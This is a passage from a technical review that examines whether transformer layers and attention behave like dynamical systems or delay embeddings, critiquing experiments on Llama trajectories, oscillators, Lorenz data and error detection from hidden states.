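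The theorem for driven systems that needs only $2d+1$ readings assumes that the observer knows the inputs. An analyst usually knows the tokens, but one who also has the weights can run the network and read its internal states directly, so only an analyst without the weights needs to reconstruct them.

| Condition | Layer axis | Position axis |
|---|---|---|
| State | Vectors at all positions, plus the layer number | Stored keys and values at every layer |
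| One fixed rule | Only with the layer number in the state, or if layers share weights | Yes, for a given next token |
| Finite dimension | Yes, for a text of fixed length | Grows with each token until the window is full |
| Smooth and invertible | Smooth, but with no guaranteed inverse | Invertible until the window is full; choosing a token is not smooth |
| Number of readings | One per sublayer, so 64 in Llama 3.1 8B | One per token, while the state also grows |
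| Inputs | None after the first layer | Tokens from a text or from the model itself |
| Long-run attractor | No, the path ends first | None while the context grows |
| Anything hidden | Not with the weights | Not with the weights and the tokens |

### Residual updates as Euler steps

Many researchers still treat depth as time, usually because of a resemblance to Euler's method. This method solves a differential equation $dx/dt=f(x)$ approximately, by taking short straight steps of length $\eta$:

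$$x(t+\eta)\approx x(t)+\eta f(x(t)).$$

With $\eta=1$, the right-hand side has the form of a residual update. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) calls the match exact, which is true algebraically. But we can write any update in this form by defining $f$ as the output minus the input, so the form alone isn't evidence that the layers follow a smooth curve.

The accuracy of an Euler approximation depends on the step size. The exact solution of $dx/dt=-3x$, starting from 1, decays to about 0.05 after one unit of time, and ten Euler steps of 0.1 end at about 0.03. Steps of length 1 give −2, 4 and −8, so the approximation grows in magnitude while the true solution shrinks.

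According to Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, the comparison requires multiplying the attention and feed-forward outputs by $\eta$ and assuming that the layers are samples of a single rule that varies continuously with depth. This rule must stay the same as the steps get shorter and the number of layers grows. The difference between one block and the exact solution is then of order $\eta^2$. Their derivation leaves out layer normalisation, and $\eta$ is 1 in a real block, so a bound for small $\eta$ doesn't guarantee that the difference is small there. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit, in which the number of layers $L$ goes to infinity and the updates shrink in proportion to $1/L$. A trained model has a fixed number of layers, and ordinary training doesn't require neighbouring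 layers to be similar.

*IIET* (2025) treats the residual update as a first-order approximation with significant truncation errors. Calling these errors assumes that the network should follow an exact solution. But training fitted the weights to steps of length 1, so they may be suited to producing the network's actual output rather than that solution.

The Euler view has practical uses even if no such solution exists. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each attention block and each feed-forward layer of two small Qwen3 models its own differential equation, solved over one unit of time. They replaced the single Euler step with a more accurate solver that evaluates each block four times, trained the models for another 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned them on eight scientific tasks. The average share of exactly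 correct answers rose from 10.1 to 17.8 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 13.4 to 24.3 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Part of the gain could come from the additional computation and training. A control trained on the same data, with each block simply repeated four times, reached 12.0 percent at the smaller size, so the solver's way of combining the four evaluations seems to help. This doesn't show that the original Qwen3 was following a curve, and Fan and colleagues explicitly don't claim a unique underlying trajectory. If the original model had closely followed a curve, switching to a better solver without retraining should have left its outputs almost unchanged.

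### Tokens as particles

Another approach treats the vectors at different positions as particles that attract each other through attention. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys the theory. In its basic model, each token is a point $x_i$ on a sphere and moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\Bigr),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_m}}.$$

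The weights $a_{ij}$ are a softmax of how well the points align, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates them on the closest neighbours. The operator $P_{x_i}$ stands in for layer normalisation by removing the part of the movement that would take the point off the sphere.

The model is heavily simplified. It has a single attention head, no feed-forward layers and no causal mask, so every token also attends to later ones. The query, key and value matrices are the identity at every depth. These simplifications let it meet several of the theorems' conditions, because its states form a compact manifold and one smooth, reversible rule moves them.

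It also has a true attractor. In three or more dimensions, for almost every starting arrangement, all the points converge to a single one, so every token ends up with the same vector and nothing of the text is left. For large $\beta$, the points can first gather into several clusters, which last for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$ before merging. Rigollet considers these temporary clusters the desirable state, since a network that sends every input to one point can express very little. On this account, the useful computation happens before the points converge, but Takens's corollary for a single recording recovers only the set that the trajectory eventually approaches.

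The speed of the collapse depends on where normalisation happens. If it comes after attention, the gap between the points' alignment and perfect alignment eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. If it comes before, as in GPT and Llama models, the gap shrinks only like $1/t^2$. At $t=10$, $e^{-2t}$ is about two billionths, while $1/t^2$ is one hundredth.

Rigollet shows that in ALBERT, a trained network, more and more pairs of token vectors point in nearly the same direction as depth increases. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it comes much closer to applying a fixed rule than most language models do.

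### Continuity, rotation and pull in Llama

The theorems don't cover this axis, so experiments on ordinary trained models have to be judged without them. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the 4,096 entries in the residual stream, they correlated the values before and after each sublayer across the passages. The correlations started above 0.8 and rose with depth. They found this continuity surprising, because nothing in the architecture seems to favour one set of coordinates over another.

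The residual connection alone would produce much of this correlation, because each sublayer adds to the existing value. If the addition were uncorrelated with that value and had three quarters of its standard deviation, the correlation between the values before and after would still be 0.8. This holds in any set of coordinates, because addition works the same way in all of them. The measurements do show that updates are moderate relative to the existing values, and that attention changes the vector less than the feed-forward layers do. Neither finding depends on dynamical systems theory.

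They also plotted each entry's value against its rate of change from sublayer to sublayer. This is almost a delay plot, since a value and its change contain the same information as two consecutive values. The paths circled 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. They likened the loops to unstable periodic orbits.

But any series that goes up and down makes loops when its value is plotted against its rate of change, because the path moves right while the rate is positive and left while it is negative. Even a random walk with 64 readings and independent, normally distributed steps makes about eight turns on average if the rate of change is the next step, and about eleven if it is the mean of the steps on either side. Shuffling the plotted points gives an average of zero turns for any series, because each order is as likely as its reverse,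 which turns in the opposite direction. The shuffled control therefore can't distinguish a periodic orbit from a random walk. The conference version of the work no longer mentions periodic orbits.

The claim about attractors comes from an intervention. Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the residual stream to its two main directions of variation, moved the model's state to each point on a grid in that plane at various layers, and followed it for the next 12 sublayers. In the preprint, states displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered well, while those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from the normal path. In the conference version, they call the result preliminary and report a pull towards the original position at layers 0 and 7 but not at later ones, so only layer 7 shows recovery in both versions.

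A return of this kind would be informative because each layer only adds to the stream, so a displacement stays there unless later layers counteract it. Comparing the distances before and after those layers is enough to show whether they do. To call the result an attractor, we would also need to show that states from a whole region keep approaching the same set. A test of twelve sublayers with different weights on one prompt can't establish that.

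### A stable point in two summary numbers

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest evidence for something like an attractor. It describes a whole document at each layer by two numbers, rather than following individual vectors. The first is the distance between the document's average vector and that of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary.

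They computed these for 96 long documents in eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers, and in 156 untrained versions with random weights inside the layers. The trained models all moved into the same small region, usually within the first ninth of their depth, and stayed there. Their typical positions in the later layers differed by a factor of about 1.2. Groups of untrained networks with the same initialisation scheme differed by factors of roughly 2 to 25, and most of them drifted out of the region in one of two directions.

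So far this is a comparison of positions. Song and colleagues then fitted a rule for the next step,

$$v_{t+1}=\alpha v_t+F(x_t)+\text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ is the position in the plane of the two numbers (on a logarithmic scale) and $v_t$ is the previous step. Near the centre of the region, the average push $F$ pointed back towards the centre from all sides in trained models. In untrained ones, it pointed back along one direction and away along the other.

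The pull is weak. At the fitted rate of 0.011 per layer, a displacement would shrink by about 40 percent over 48 layers, with an error range of roughly 20 to 75 percent. At any single layer, the noise is larger than the pull. The fit also assumes that the pull depends only on position and not on the layer. This is a strong assumption because each layer has different weights, and a change in what the layers do could look like an effect of position.

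Still, the dynamical description adds information that position alone does not give. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with public training checkpoints, the later layers lie inside the region before training begins, so position alone would group this random network with the trained ones. But its $\alpha$ before training matches that of the other untrained networks, and it drops to nearly zero between training steps 256 and 512.

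The term $\alpha v_t$ also bears on reconstruction. Two summary numbers are a partial observation of a very large state, and the previous step supplies one delayed reading. In untrained networks $\alpha$ is 0.29, so the delayed reading improves the prediction. In the trained models $\alpha$ is −0.001, so on this linear test the delayed reading adds nothing to the current one.

### Does movement reveal errors in reasoning?

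Other researchers have tested whether the path through the layers can be used to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question with one candidate answer at a time and recorded how the hidden state changed from each layer to the next. They combined these displacements into a sequence covering all layers and tokens, and trained a small recurrent network to judge from it whether the answer was correct.

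They first tried measures from mechanics, such as speed, acceleration and curvature, but none worked consistently across datasets. The trained reader did better. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it averaged 79.3 percent on eight other datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear classifier on the hidden states of one middle layer. Some of this margin comes from a strange result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The reader scored 96.9 percent on it, while a reader trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1 percent. Without BoolQ, the margin falls from about nine points to four.

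The controls give mixed support to the idea that movement is what matters. A reader given the same displacements without their order averaged 73.2 percent, so order seems to matter. But removing the order also removes the information about which layer each displacement came from, and that loss alone might explain the lower accuracy. A reader given the raw hidden states averaged 83.6 percent, better than the reader given ordered displacements. When the training data came from a different set, OpenBookQA, the displacements gave better accuracy than the hidden states, 76.8 percent to 69.9 percent.

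*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests the same displacement reader under a stricter rule, which requires the correct answer to outscore every wrong one. When trained on ARC-Challenge, the displacement reader averaged 63.2 percent on unseen datasets, and a linear classifier averaged 64.1. With the other five training sets, the displacement reader led by 3 to 13 points. The paper argues that motion "under-determines the computation", because the same change can mean different things depending on where it starts. Its own detector adds two descriptions of location, a coarse one that assigns the state to one of 128 regions and a finer one that records the direction of the hidden state at six middle layers. With these additions, the average after training on ARC-Challenge rose to 75.2 percent.

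This fits how a layer works, since the hidden states going into a layer determine the step it adds, but the step alone doesn't determine where it began. However, adding up a complete list of displacements gives every later hidden state relative to the first, so the missing information is mostly information that the trained reader fails to extract. The improvement comes from location, and the location readers treat the layers as an unordered set. The results therefore support using hidden states from several layers together, but they can be explained equally well by treating those states as a list of vectors, without assuming a dynamical system.

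Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, also limits the analysis to geometry. Manson measured how sharply the path through the layers bends in two small models when one word of a prompt becomes more emotionally or morally charged, such as when "practice your delivery repeatedly" becomes "practice your delivery desperately". Across 20 sets of prompts, the average curvature in LLaMA3.2-3b changed by less than 1 percent. Stronger wording had a significantly larger effect than moderate wording in two of eight comparisons, both for positive wording in LLaMA. The study didn't use scrambled prompts or networks with random weights for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the bending reflects meaning or just the change of word.

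## In what sense is attention a delay embedding?

An attention head and a delay map both start from a series of past readings. The delay map lists them, while the head adds them, and the list can't always be recovered from the sum. The comparison is simplest when each position holds one real number, like the cosines from the point on a circle.

### A list and a sum

In the delay vector $(y_t, y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-n+1})$, each reading has its own coordinate, so changing one of them leaves the other coordinates alone.

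A transformer first turns each reading into a vector. Without positional encoding, this vector is $y_{t-\ell}\,w$, where $w$ is a fixed row of learned numbers. Duthé and colleagues write the head's output as a weighted sum over lags. In lightly adapted notation, it is

$$z_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1}\alpha_{t,\ell}\,y_{t-\ell}\,wW_V=\Bigl(\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1}\alpha_{t,\ell}\,y_{t-\ell}\Bigr)wW_V,\qquad \alpha_{t,\ell}>0,\quad \sum_{\ell}\alpha_{t,\ell}=1.$$

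Here $\alpha_{t,\ell}$ is the weight on the reading from $\ell$ ticks ago, and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. The vector $wW_V$ is the same for every input, so the head contributes only one new number, no matter how wide its vectors are. That number is a weighted average of the readings, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

On the circle with a step of 30 degrees, the point at 90 degrees has the delay vector (0, 0.5), and the point at −60 degrees has (0.5, 0). The delay map separates them, but a head that weights the last two readings equally returns 0.25 for both. Changing the weights, even making them depend on the readings, only changes which points share an output. The average is still a single number that varies continuously around the circle, and any such number has the same value at some pair of opposite points.

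### Fixed and changing weights

If the attention weights are the same for every input, the head is a linear filter of the delay vector, and the filtered-delay theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli could apply. The weights are fixed in this way when the queries and keys carry only position information, so that the scores don't depend on the readings. Each head then supplies one row of the theorem's matrix $B$, and the residual connection supplies another, which contains only the current reading. The theorem requires more than $2d$ independent rows. Along with the residual connection, a circle therefore needs at least two heads, and the Lorenz attractor at least four. The heads also need different patterns of weights, because two heads with the same pattern return the same number.

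Even a fixed filter can destroy the signal. If a point moves around the circle at 30 degrees per step, twelve readings cover one full turn. Together they make a good delay vector, but their unweighted average is zero wherever the point starts. The theorem's conditions on short cycles exclude this case, since every point on the circle returns to its start after twelve steps.

In ordinary attention, the weights depend on the readings, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose a head scores the current and previous readings by multiplying each by the current reading and by 20. At an angle of about 14.6 degrees, the two readings are 0.968 and 0.964, and the previous one gets a weight of 0.48. At −14.6 degrees, they are 0.968 and 0.712, and the previous one gets a weight of 0.007. The weighted average is 0.966 in both cases. The current reading is also the same, so the two states remain indistinguishable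 even with the residual connection. With equal weights, the averages would have been 0.966 and 0.840.

An analyst can record the attention weights for one input and write down a linear filter that reproduces the head's output exactly. This can help explain what the head did with that input, but the filter changes with the input, and the theorem needs a single matrix for all states.

Changing weights don't always cause a failure, though. The dimension count behind the theorem doesn't depend on linearity, and almost every smooth map from delay vectors to more than $2d$ numbers sends different states to different outputs. But attention heads are a narrow family of maps, so they could be among the exceptions.

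### What the other components add

Positional encoding lets the weight on a reading depend on its lag. When Duthé and colleagues left it out in an experiment on a nonlinear oscillator, the heads gave nearly equal weight to all five readings.

Rotary position encoding changes only the attention weights, while the older additive encoding also puts the position vector $p_\ell$ into the values, which adds $\sum_\ell\alpha_{t,\ell}\,p_\ell W_V$ to the output. If the weights change with the readings, this term changes too, and the output is no longer confined to a single direction.

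Additional heads compute averages with different weights, and the output matrix can place the results in separate directions. If each lag has its own head, with nearly all of that head's weight on that lag, the heads together produce the delay vector almost exactly. The output matrix can also give different heads opposite signs, so the model can subtract one reading from another.

The residual connection preserves the current reading. On the circle, the points at 90 and −60 degrees have the same average, 0.25, but different current readings, 0 and 0.5. Doubling the average and subtracting the current reading gives the previous one, so a single head with equal weights and a residual connection can recover a delay vector of two readings. With three readings, this setup would recover only the sum of the two older ones.

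The feed-forward layer normally comes after attention. It can compute a complicated function of the numbers it receives, such as the next reading of a nonlinear system, but it can't separate two states that arrive as the same vector. If a feed-forward layer comes before attention and receives the position of each reading, it can write each one in a different direction. The readings then stay separate when attention adds the vectors, much as they would in a list. This works best when the model always receives a window of the same length, because each position then corresponds to a fixed lag. In a growing text, a token's position stays the same while its lag increases with every new token.

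### One oscillator, two stiffnesses

Duthé and colleagues tested a single head on a mass attached to a spring. The mass was 1 kg, with light damping, and they simulated its release from 10 mm and sampled its position 25 times a second. The next position follows exactly from the last two:

$$x_{t+1}=a_1x_t+a_2x_{t-1},\qquad a_1=2e^{-c\Delta t/2m}\cos(\omega\Delta t),\qquad a_2=-e^{-c\Delta t/m}.$$

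Here $m$ is the mass, $k$ the spring stiffness, $c=0.5$ the damping, $\Delta t$ the time between samples, and $\omega=\sqrt{k/m-c^2/4m^2}$ the frequency in radians per second.

They switched off the residual connection and the feed-forward layer, so that the prediction came from the head alone. Apart from a term due to positional encoding, the head computes

$$\hat{x}_{t+1}=w_o\bigl(\alpha_{t,0}\,x_t+\alpha_{t,1}\,x_{t-1}\bigr),$$

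where $w_o$ is a single learned multiplier. It can be negative, but the two weights can't, so with constant weights both coefficients have the same sign.

At a stiffness of 2000 N/m, the reported coefficients are −0.4352 and −0.9802. (The formula gives −0.428 for the first, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Both are negative, so a multiplier of −1.415 with weights of 0.31 and 0.69 would reproduce them. The trained head reproduced the oscillation, including its frequency of 7.12 Hz.

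At 500 N/m the mass moves more slowly, and the coefficients are about 1.24 and −0.98. Because these have opposite signs, no single multiplier can produce them from two positive weights. The trained head's predictions still looked like an oscillation, but their spectrum had no clear peak at the true frequency of 3.56 Hz.

A model with two heads succeeded. Two heads can produce the required coefficients if, for example, one has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a multiplier of 1.70, and the other has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a multiplier of −1.44. The coefficients are then $1.70\times0.9-1.44\times0.2=1.24$ and $1.70\times0.1-1.44\times0.8=-0.98$. The trained model learned multipliers of 1.087 and −1.244. With constant weights, these allow a first coefficient of at most 1.087, below the required 1.24. The trained model therefore either only approximates the rule or varies its weights to make up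 the difference.

Changing weights also make the sign argument for a single head incomplete. In this model, positional encoding adds an offset to each reading, and the scores are proportional to products of the shifted readings. A small change in a reading therefore changes the weights slightly, and a large offset can amplify that change into a sizeable effect on the output. This can even give the two lags opposite signs.

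Calculus shows how far this can go. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the older reading when the mass is at rest, and let $L=\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. At rest the prediction has to be zero, and the model has no separate constant to cancel the offsets, so they must cancel each other. Differentiating the head's output under this condition gives

$$\frac{\text{coefficient of older reading}}{\text{coefficient of newer reading}}=\frac{\alpha\,\bigl(1+(1-\alpha)L\bigr)}{(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(1-(1+\alpha)L\bigr)}.$$

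When this ratio is negative, it lies either between −0.04 and 0 or below −3.2. The softer spring's rule has a ratio of −0.79, so a single head still can't reproduce it. This limit depends on the output having no constant term. With one, the offsets wouldn't need to cancel, and a single head with large enough offsets could approximate the mixed-sign rule as closely as desired.

The residual connection would also have solved the problem. With it switched on, the model could add 2.22 times the current reading to −1.96 times the equal-weight average of the two readings, which again gives coefficients of 1.24 and −0.98. Duthé and colleagues present the failure as a property of their simplified model, not of transformers in practice.

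The failure comes from the arithmetic of the next prediction, not from state reconstruction. Two positions determine the position and velocity of the mass at either stiffness, so the delay vector contains the full state in both cases, and reconstruction theory gives no reason to expect a different result for the softer spring. Even where the single head succeeds, it outputs one number, the predicted position, and the state is still in the two input readings.

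### Dynamic mode decomposition with attention

In *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026) compare attention with dynamic mode decomposition, an established method for learning linear rules from recordings. The method fits a matrix $A$ such that $w_{k+1}\approx Aw_k$, where $w_k$ is the vector of measurements at time $k$, by minimising the total squared error over all recorded steps.

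The method is very limited when there is only one measurement. The matrix is then a single number $a$, and the prediction after $k$ steps is $a^kw_0$, which can grow, shrink or flip sign at every step but can't follow a slow oscillation. The time-delayed version adds earlier measurements:

$$w_n\approx A_{n-1}w_{n-1}+\dots+A_0w_0.$$

For the circle with a step of 30 degrees, two delays give an exact rule. The next cosine is 1.732 times the current one, minus the previous one. At 90 degrees, the current and previous cosines are (0, 0.5), so the rule gives −0.5, which is the cosine of the next angle, 120 degrees.

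Alcalde and colleagues replace each term $A_kw_k$ with

$$\alpha_{n-1,k}\,V\,\mathrm{FF}(w_k,k/n).$$

The feed-forward layer FF is applied first, to each measurement together with its position in the window, $k/n$. The matrix $V$ turns the result into a contribution to the prediction, and the attention weight $\alpha_{n-1,k}$ depends on how the latest measurement compares with the others. Only the latest measurement is used as a query, so the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the window length. The paper describes the model as a nonlinear generalisation of time-delayed dynamic mode decomposition.

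In this arrangement, the feed-forward layer processes each measurement separately. If the attention weights were constant, the prediction would be a sum of separate functions, one for each lag, and no measurement could alter the effect of another. The measurements can therefore interact only because the weights change, which is also why the filtered-delay theorem does not apply to attention.

Placing the feed-forward layer first also avoids the sign restriction. One of the preprint's tests uses a sine wave sampled 50 times per cycle, for which the exact coefficients are 1.98 and −1. Constant positive weights are enough here because the feed-forward layer can distinguish the older reading and reverse its sign. The transformer's root-mean-square error was 0.048, and its predictions gradually drifted out of phase. The linear method's error was about $10^{-13}$. The linear method also did better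 at forecasting the lift on an aircraft wing at steeper angles than those in the training data, with a lowest error of 0.025 compared with 0.039.

The transformer does better when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. Given three delayed readings of one Lorenz variable, its predictions switched between the two sides of the butterfly-shaped attractor an average of 27.6 times, close to the true system's 28.6. The linear method's predictions almost never switched, and those of a feed-forward network with delays but no attention switched only 8.4 times.

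The last comparison suggests that attention helps in this design, since access to delayed readings wasn't enough for the ordinary feed-forward network. But it doesn't show that attention creates the embedding. All three models receive the delayed readings as input, and the attention layer's output has only as many dimensions as the measurement. With one Lorenz variable, the output is a single number, which can't serve as coordinates for the attractor. The correspondence with dynamic mode decomposition relates two ways of predicting from a delay vector that already exists.

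*LETS Forecast* (2025) explicitly separates these roles in its model, DeepEDM. The model first builds delay vectors and then uses softmax attention for kernel regression, which predicts the future from similar moments in the past. It compares the current delay vector with earlier ones and averages what came after them, giving the closest matches the most weight. Positive weights that add up to 1 suit this task because the model is averaging several estimates of the same quantity. They were a handicap in the oscillator experiment because the head had to subtract one reading from another.

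### Haylett's explicit delays

Kevin Haylett makes the stronger claim that attention in language models is itself a phase-space embedding, where phase space is the set of all possible states. On this view, a sentence is a trajectory through a space of meanings, words are sparse samples of that trajectory, and a reader reconstructs it from them, as in Takens's theorem. Haylett also built a language model that replaces attention with explicit delays.

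*The Second Forgetting*, an essay critical of Haylett's larger theory of meaning, describes the design. The model uses a fixed buffer of delayed tokens instead of a matrix that compares every token with every other, so its computation grows only linearly with the length of the text and its memory use stays constant. The essay acknowledges that the model runs and generates coherent text, and it describes the architecture as the strong half of the project. It doesn't compare the model with an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data, so readers can't tell from it whether the replacement reduces performance, or by how much.

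One reported result is that duplicating the training set improved the model's score on held-out text. According to the essay, the project treats this as a paradox for statistical learning and explains it by "geometric learning". But the model took more training steps on the duplicated set, which could explain the improvement. This would be easy to test by training on the original set for the same number of steps. The essay also objects that the project describes attractors in the trained model without a method to measure them, and infers their shapes from ordinary training curves.

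More generally, *The Second Forgetting* argues that a working model is evidence about what predicts tokens, not about what meaning is. It compares such a model to an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. An n-gram model shows that conditional probabilities are useful for prediction, but not that meaning consists of them.

A similar objection applies to the narrower claim about attention. If a model with explicit delays can write coherent text, delays are enough for that task, but this doesn't show that attention performs the same operation, since two different mechanisms can both predict text well.

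The two mechanisms differ most clearly when the relevant word can be at any distance. Suppose a text contains a door code and, later, a question about it. An attention head can match the question to the earlier sentence and copy the code, whether it appeared 20 or 2,000 tokens ago, as long as it is still in the context window. A buffer of fixed delays holds the code in a slot that depends on its distance from the question, so the rest of the network has to learn to read it from every slot. Once the code has left the buffer, the model can use it only if it has stored it elsewhere. Comparing how well the two architectures recall the code at increasing distances would test Haylett's claim more directly than comparing the coherence of the text they generate.

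## Do transformers trained on physical signals recover the unobserved state?

The algebra of attention limits what a head can compute, but learning what a trained model computes within those limits requires testing it. Simulated physical systems are useful for this because the researcher knows the full state, can give the model only part of it, and can then look for the rest in the hidden states.

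### One noisy Lorenz variable

Ostrow and colleagues simulated 2,000 trajectories of the Lorenz system and trained small networks to predict the next value of one of its three variables. They added random noise with a variance of 0.1 to every reading. Some networks were one-layer transformers, and the others used a linear recurrent unit, a simple type of state-space model. They trained about 25 networks of each type at each of four widths, from 10 to 100. In both types, only the sequence layer mixes readings from different times, and a feed-forward network uses its output to make the prediction.

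They evaluated this output in three ways. For *decoding*, they trained separate linear and nonlinear readers to compute the two missing variables from it. For *neighbour overlap*, they found the 20 moments closest to each moment in the true state and the 20 closest in the layer's output, then computed the fraction that appeared in both lists. For *unfolding*, they took moments with similar outputs and calculated how much the signal varied among them over the next ten steps. This variation should be small if the output determines the state.

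The state-space models did better on all of these measures before any training. The transformers started far behind and gradually approached them. The filtered-delay theorem suggests why. The recurrent layer updates its internal vector by $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the input and $A$ is diagonal. An entry with diagonal value $\lambda$ therefore holds a multiple of

$$u_t+\lambda u_{t-1}+\lambda^2u_{t-2}+\dots$$

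These weights are fixed, and random values of $\lambda$ give each entry a different pattern of weights, so even an untrained layer is close to the kind of filter the theorem covers. An untrained attention head computes something closer to a plain average. Ng and Kutz also use Takens's theorem to explain why linear recurrent networks do well on dynamical data.

Among the trained networks, better prediction correlated with better nonlinear decoding (0.76), greater neighbour overlap (0.64) and better linear decoding (0.56). These correlations pool both architectures and all four widths. The state-space models were better at both decoding and prediction, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two architectures. The unfolding measure, the most direct test of whether the output determines the future, did not correlate with performance. Ostrow and colleagues think this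 is because their feed-forward networks were large enough to handle even a complicated embedding.

They also trained feed-forward networks on explicit delay vectors of 10 to 100 readings. These networks did about as well as the state-space models and significantly better than the transformers at every noise level. So the attention layer recovered much of the missing state, but a plain list of readings was a better basis for prediction.

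However, the state-space models' error grew by a larger percentage than the transformers' when the noise variance rose from 0 to 0.1. Of two example networks trained without noise, only the state-space model produced output resembling the Lorenz butterfly, but that output was heavily squashed. Its effective dimension was 1.29, compared with about 2 for the attractor by the same measure and 2.47 for the transformer's output.

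### Three readings or four

If a model needs past readings to replace missing variables, it should fail when given too few readings. Duthé and colleagues tested this with two 1 kg masses connected by springs. The state has four dimensions: two positions and two velocities. The system vibrates at two frequencies at once, and a good prediction has to contain both.

They used attention without a feed-forward layer. With the positions of both masses, three time steps were enough to reproduce both frequencies. With only the first mass's position, three readings failed, and a single low-frequency component dominated the predicted signal. Four readings restored both frequencies. (The reported frequencies are 4.1 and 9.5 Hz, although the stated masses and springs give 3.3 Hz for the slower one.)

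Takens's theorem would guarantee success with nine readings, since $2d+1=9$ when $d=4$. The number four comes from linear observability, since $n$ readings of a linear system can determine an $n$-dimensional state. The experiment therefore agrees with linear systems theory, and Takens's theorem adds nothing to the prediction.

There may also be a simpler reason why the fourth reading helped so much. If Duthé and colleagues sampled this system 25 times a second, as they did with their single spring, the exact rule for the next position is approximately

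$$x_{t+1}=-0.07\,x_t+0.00\,x_{t-1}-0.13\,x_{t-2}-0.94\,x_{t-3}.$$

Four time steps last about half a cycle of the slow vibration and one and a half cycles of the fast one, so both nearly reverse sign over that interval. A model could predict well by changing the sign of the oldest reading, without combining four readings into a state. The trained model's attention was spread over several readings, so it may not have relied on this shortcut, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. Repeating the experiment at another sampling rate would help settle this, although a single head might then be restricted by the same sign limit that affected the softer spring.

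### Predicting without separating the states

Duthé and colleagues next added a feed-forward layer and turned to the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system that settles into a repeating cycle. Its state is a position and a velocity. When the model received both, the mean squared error was around $10^{-7}$ with or without attention. With only positions as input, attention over five readings reduced the error considerably.

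| Model, given positions only | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, current position | 0.0249 |
| Polynomial regression, five positions | 0.0022 |
| Attention, width 1, no positional encoding | 0.0018 |
| Attention, width 2, no positional encoding | 0.0018 |
| Attention, width 1, positional encoding | 0.00058 |
| Attention, width 2, positional encoding | 0.00002 |

The width is the number of entries in the vector that goes to the feed-forward layer. At width 1, the vector is a single number, so the model must represent some different states of the cycle with the same number, as with the point on a circle. These models still predict fairly well because the number can itself be a rough forecast of the next position. With positional encoding, adding a second entry cut the error by a factor of 28, and plots of the two entries show a closed loop like the original cycle.

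Without positional encoding, the second entry made almost no difference. The heads in those models gave all five readings nearly equal weight, so the feed-forward layer received the current position and something close to a plain average. For points on the cycle, these two numbers should be enough to tell whether the position is rising or falling, but the trained models didn't make good use of them.

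A similar problem appeared in the Chafee–Infante equation, which describes a quantity $u$ that spreads along a line and reacts with itself:

$$u_t=u-u^3+0.16\,u_{xx}.$$

The value of $u$ is zero at both ends, $x=0$ and $x=\pi$. In the long run, the solutions lie on a two-dimensional surface, and the amplitudes of three waves, $\sin x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\sin 3x$, describe them. Duthé and colleagues gave the transformer five successive readings of $u$ at a single point near one end. By Takens's theorem, $2d+1$ readings should generically be enough to reconstruct the state, which is five for a two-dimensional surface.

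With width 2, the hidden states nevertheless collapsed into a thick curve instead of a surface. The errors varied greatly between training runs, and some were worse than those of a feed-forward network given only the current reading. With width 3, the median errors were lowest, and the hidden states formed a surface in nine of the roughly ten runs plotted. Position on that surface determined the sizes of all three waves. Duthé and colleagues conclude that the readings contained enough information but that two coordinates left too little room to unfold it.

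The algebra of their model casts doubt on this explanation. Without positional encoding, the head supplies only one number at any width, and the residual connection supplies one more, so the vector reaching the feed-forward layer lies in a plane at either width. Both widths allow the same averages, so the third entry adds no capacity. Since positional encoding made no systematic difference to the errors, the advantage of width 3 in those models probably came from easier training.

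Duthé and colleagues also suggest that symmetry contributed to the failure. If $u$ is a solution, so is $-u$, and they argue that this makes the delay map send different states to the same point. But changing the sign of the solution changes the sign of every reading, so the delay vectors for $u$ and $-u$ are opposites and remain distinct unless all the readings are zero. Their evidence is a plot of two successive readings, in which separate parts of the surface nearly overlap. Two readings may be too few to separate the states, or the states may be so close together that small errors make them indistinguishable.

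A sensor at the midpoint would give a non-generic observation. The wave $\sin 2x$ is always zero there, and reflecting a solution left to right changes only the sign of that wave. A solution and its reflection would therefore give identical readings forever, and no number of delays could tell them apart. The sensor near the end avoids this problem.

The last experiment concerns fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular cycle. The details of the cycle depend on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. The transformer received the velocity at one point at a range of Reynolds numbers, and its average one-step error stayed below about 0.023 at each. But the hidden states for different Reynolds numbers overlapped heavily.

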